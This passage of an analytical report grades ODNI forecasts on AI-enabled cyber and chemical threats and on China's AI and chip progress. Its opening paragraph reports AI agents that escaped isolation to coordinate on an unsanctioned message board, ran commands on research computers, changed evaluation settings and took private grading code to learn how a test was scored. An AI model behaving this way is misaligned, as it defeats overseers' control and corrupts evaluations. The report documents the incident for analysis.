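An August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

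The incident makes the high degree of autonomy that Anthropic described more believable, although the agents involved were newer and worked under different conditions. It also exposes a gap in the 2025 edition. ODNI arranged that edition by actor, and an accident at an American company does not fit in a chapter on China or on criminals. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

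ODNI came closer in March 2026, four months before the break-in. Its analysts wrote that uses of AI in defence and intelligence carried risks of "AI autonomy" that needed careful engineering before broad deployment. Gabbard went further and spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Both warnings identified the right kind of danger, but neither gave a probability or described an event specific enough to test.

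### Chemical weapons

No public evidence shows that anyone had made an AI-designed chemical weapon by the March 2025 deadline or by December 2026. The attacks documented in the assessments used older methods. The 2024 edition lists the Syrian military's use of chlorine and sarin. The 2025 edition covers Russia's use of Novichok nerve agents in assassination attempts and hundreds of reported chemical attacks on Ukrainian forces since late 2022. But a state that developed a new agent would hide it, so the lack of evidence means less than it would for malware, which victims can find on their own computers.

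Software could design chemical agents before ODNI wrote about the possibility. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that drug discovery software had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, including some known nerve agents. The scientists did not make any of the molecules, and designing an agent does not solve the separate problems of making, stabilising and delivering it. In 2024, ODNI described AI drug discovery in the same section as the clause on chemical weapons, but did not point out that the same methods could serve both purposes.

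Anthropic's risk ratings for its own models are the closest recent evidence on what AI could contribute. The company uses a lower threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. The higher threshold is relevant here because ODNI wrote of "new" chemical weapons. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

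*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is reassuring about beginners, but it provides little evidence about the 2024 clause. The tasks were in biology, not chemistry, and the mid-2025 models were well behind those of late 2026. A state weapons programme would also employ trained chemists, who might benefit far more from the same model.

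### Verdicts

| Claim | Likelihood term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: data analysis "can make" cyber attacks more effective | None | True of any period; not scorable |
| 2024: AI-generated computer viruses | None | Happened by the deadline, but already public when ODNI wrote; no score |
| 2024: new chemical weapons from AI | None | No public case by the deadline or by December 2026; no score |
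| 2024: China is improving its AI "for intelligence operations" | None | A report of the present; the Anthropic case supports it |
| 2025: the PLA plans to use language models to "enable attack networks" | "Probably" (55–80%) | Not scorable; unclear meaning and an intention outsiders can't observe |
| 2026 testimony: AI will accelerate cyber threats | "Likely" (55–80%) | Still open; needs a published baseline |

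## China's AI ambitions

The 2025 Annual Threat Assessment states that China "almost certainly" has a strategy to become the leading AI power by 2030, which is the most confident judgment about AI in the 2023–2025 assessments. The assessments also contain forecasts about Chinese chip production. Two of these forecasts include numbers, which should make them easier to check than anything ODNI wrote about deepfakes or hacking.

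### Surveillance and weapons

In 2023, ODNI wrote that China's AI and data analysis "could expand beyond domestic use". This was the last bullet point in a passage on influence operations, and ODNI did not say whether it meant propaganda, policing or spying. The expansion had probably already begun. One page earlier, ODNI had warned that Chinese industry's exports of cyber-related technology added to the threat of "technology-driven authoritarianism globally".

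A year later, ODNI wrote that China's intelligence services would try to use more monitoring and advanced analysis against political targets abroad. The protest-monitoring tool that OpenAI's users were building fits that description.

The 2024 edition also called Chinese AI companies "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance technologies. This was a claim about the present rather than a forecast, and the analysts gave no market share, accuracy test or ranking to support it. They did not claim that China led in language models.

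The 2024 assessment said the PLA was "researching" military uses of AI such as missile guidance, which is a weak claim to make about a large modern army. A Pentagon report quoted in Biometric Update's *China's use of AI, biometrics pose significant, persistent threats, DOD says* makes the stronger claim that the PLA expects to field a range of "algorithmic warfare" capabilities by 2030 that divide work between people and machines in different ways. The Pentagon also found that Chinese defence organisations had used public purchasing platforms to get better access to civilian AI, including image and object recognition.

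The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment describes new command systems that give PLA officers a fuller picture of a battle and help them plan and make decisions, but it does not say how much of this AI does. Purchases and plans are evidence that the PLA wants AI in its weapons, but much weaker evidence that the weapons work, especially since the assessment notes that China "lacks recent warfighting experience".

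### What was "almost certain"

The 2025 Annual Threat Assessment says that China "almost certainly has" a national strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". "Almost certainly" means a probability of 95–99%, and here it applies only to the strategy's existence. ODNI gave no probability that the strategy would succeed, so an analyst could have agreed with the sentence whether they put China's chance of leading the world in AI by 2030 at 5% or 90%.

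China's State Council had published such a strategy more than seven years earlier, in July 2017. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and by 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. ODNI's judgment therefore gets a near-perfect Brier score, but anyone who had read the plan could have scored as well. The most charitable explanation for the "almost" is that the analysts were inferring a rivalry from a plan for China's own development, since "displace" and "most influential" were ODNI's terms.

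News reports differed in how they conveyed the likelihood term. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* quoted the sentence in full, including "almost certainly has". A year later, Defense One (2026) mentioned the strategy and the date but left out the likelihood term, which matters little when the term is so strong. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *US Intelligence Agencies* mentioned the "possibility" of a national AI strategy, which understated the assessment's near certainty.

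The 2025 edition also described a "boom" in Chinese generative AI models, without naming any. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, about two months before that edition's cut-off, so the edition was reporting a boom that was already under way. The 2024 edition did not forecast it and instead praised Chinese companies' face and voice recognition.

### How close China is to leading

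ODNI did not say how to measure influence in AI. A country might have influence because its models are the best, because the rest of the world uses them, because it owns the most computing power, or because other governments adopt its rules. China's position differs a good deal on these four measures.

A common measure of Chinese AI capability is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model can match. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that require many steps. The institute did not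 directly compare Chinese and American models, but the open models it named, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese.

A Chinese model can look level with US models on one test and far behind them on another. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). A week later, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that it had scored 32.2% in a British and American evaluation of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. CAISI cautioned that it had estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, which makes the result less precise than for other models, though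 the 44-point gap is still large.

In the most recent comparison, from 4 December 2026, Moonshot's newer model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It had taken 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model. These comparisons exclude any models that Chinese and American companies have not released.

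Worldwide use is harder to count because nobody can track who runs open-weight models privately. In September 2025, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that DeepSeek had contributed to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models, but that it trailed American models in adoption. The announcement was hardly neutral, since it quoted the US commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates". Revenue is a firmer measure. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That figure understates Chinese influence, since a company in Brazil or Kenya that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers pays the developer nothing.

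China is furthest behind in computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The researchers worked partly from satellite images, using the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could draw. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of AI computing power. The figure was 19,000 in June 2025, so its capacity had quadrupled in 14 months.

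Comparing two sites exaggerates the national gap. Epoch AI estimated from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. By that estimate, China has roughly a seventh of the American total, rather than the fourteenth suggested by the two sites.

ODNI's example of China's diplomatic reach was the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in 2023 to win support for its view of how to govern AI. Co-sponsorship of United Nations resolutions is a rough measure of that reach. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI with more than 120 co-sponsors. In July, it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with more than 140. China is slightly ahead on this measure, but co-sponsoring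 a non-binding resolution commits a government to very little, and many countries co-sponsored both.

### Chips without the finest machines

Chip makers print circuits onto silicon with light, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest ones. Export controls keep these machines out of China. The 2024 edition said that China was making 7-nanometre chips with its existing equipment but "will face challenges" in making cutting-edge chips in high quality and high volume without EUV. The 2025 edition repeated the judgment. (Smaller nanometre figures stand for newer generations with more densely packed circuits.)

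Even a Chinese success would not strictly have refuted the sentence, because China could "face challenges" and still overcome them. A fairer test is whether, within a year of each edition, Chinese factories were making chips as good as the best foreign ones in comparable numbers.

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produced 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. Even Huawei's figure overstates what China could make itself, since a teardown of the company's best chip of that year found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea.

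For 2026, Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. The difference in quality makes the gap much wider:

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its strongest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei increasingly depends on, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

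The design of the Ascend 950 also suggests trouble with quality. Huawei shrank each of its two processor dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

Yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. With a hypothetical defect rate of 0.2, about 26% of the larger dies would be flawless, compared with 45% of the smaller ones, though each smaller die does less work.

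ODNI forecast the outcome correctly but did not fully identify the cause. The lack of EUV machines explains why Huawei's chips are weaker, but does not fully explain why there are so few of them. According to Epoch AI, the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026 was high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data.

Chinese developers are nevertheless using the chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek already handles substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, the system took a median of 277 milliseconds to begin answering, although it had already stored the results for most of the input. The code also runs on Nvidia's chips, so DeepSeek is not limited to Huawei's.

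Weak chips are better suited to answering users' requests than to training a new model, because training requires tens of thousands of chips to work together. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for Chinese ones is buggy and poorly documented. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers have begun using Chinese chips for some training. How far DeepSeek used them to train V4 remains disputed.

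### The 40% forecast

In 2024, ODNI also wrote that 40% of all 28-nanometre chips "are projected to be produced in China" by 2025, based on the number of new factories due to open. This chip technology is more than a decade old and does not require EUV machines. Many of these chips go into cars and household appliances.

The 2025 edition gives a figure of 39.3%, which is very close to the 2024 forecast but measures something different. The forecast was for China's share of the 28-nanometre chips produced worldwide, while the 2025 figure is its share of the world's capacity to produce logic chips (the kind that process data) of 28 nanometres and all older, larger sizes. China's share of 28-nanometre chip production could therefore be quite different from 39.3%.

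Capacity and production come apart whenever factories stand partly idle. Suppose that Chinese factories ran at 70% of capacity and all others at 90%. A 39.3% share of capacity would then yield only 33.5% of the chips:

(0.393 × 0.7) ÷ (0.393 × 0.7 + 0.607 × 0.9) = 0.335

The usage rates are invented, but new factories often take time to reach full capacity, and ODNI's forecast depended on new factories. The analysts could have avoided the problem by reporting the same quantity in both years.

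The 2023 edition used a third measure, so the three editions' figures for China's share of the chip industry can't be compared with one another. It reported that China had 11% of the world's total chip-making capacity in 2019 and that this was "forecasted to reach 18 percent in 2025". That forecast covers chips of all kinds, so the 39.3% figure can't be used to check it either.

### Closing in or held back

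Several developments support the view that China is catching up in AI. DW (2026) reports that China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind by building many open models on "good enough" technology. China also has more companies near the frontier than it did when DeepSeek's R1 appeared. CAISI noted this growing depth in November 2025, when it rated an earlier Kimi model the most capable in China. Domestic chips are also replacing Nvidia's in China. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

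The opposing case starts with the supply of chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei could not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold. That seems exaggerated, since by Epoch AI's numbers a 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. But Huawei could not increase production 13-fold in a year either, so the paper's conclusion still holds. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

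Despite the importance of chips, Chinese models are only months behind, partly because China has not had to rely on its own chips. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total computing power. Huawei also had a stockpile of foreign parts, which Epoch AI expected it to use up in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

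The next two years should therefore reveal more than the last two about how much China's AI progress depends on foreign chips. If Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones after the stockpile runs out, the limits on chips matter less than Washington has assumed. If the gap grows, the recent progress depended a good deal on foreign hardware. The evidence up to December 2026 favours China on models and the United States on nearly everything needed to run them at scale.

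### Verdicts

| Claim | Likelihood term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: Chinese AI and data analysis "could expand beyond domestic use" | None | Probably true when written; not scorable |
| 2023: China will have 18% of world chip-making capacity in 2025 | None | Checkable, but later editions' figures do not settle it |
| 2024: Chinese firms lead in voice and image recognition and surveillance | None | A report of the present, with no measure given |
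| 2024: the PLA is researching AI for missile guidance and target detection | None | A report of the present; the Pentagon describes similar aims |
| 2024: China will struggle to make cutting-edge chips without EUV; repeated in 2025 | None in 2024 ("will") | True so far; no score |
| 2024: China will make 40% of 28-nanometre chips by 2025 | None ("projected") | Unresolved; the 39.3% measures something else |
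| 2025: China has a strategy to lead in AI by 2030 | "Almost certainly" (95–99%) | True, and public since 2017 |
| 2025: China is experiencing a "boom" in generative AI | None | Accurate, but a report of the present |

It will not be clear until the end of 2030 whChina has met its goal of becoming the most influential AI power. The result will show whether China's plan worked, if someone sets the test beforehand, but not whether ODNI was right, because ODNI never said how likely China was to succeed. A reasonable test would require China to lead on at least three of four measures on 31 December 2030: the best released model, the most-used models outside China and the United States, the largest share of AI computing power, and the most governments applying its rules in their own law. The PLA's goal of fielding "algorithmic warfare" capabilities has the same deadline. Chinese-built EUV machines,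 which could change the forecast about chips, will probably arrive after 2030.
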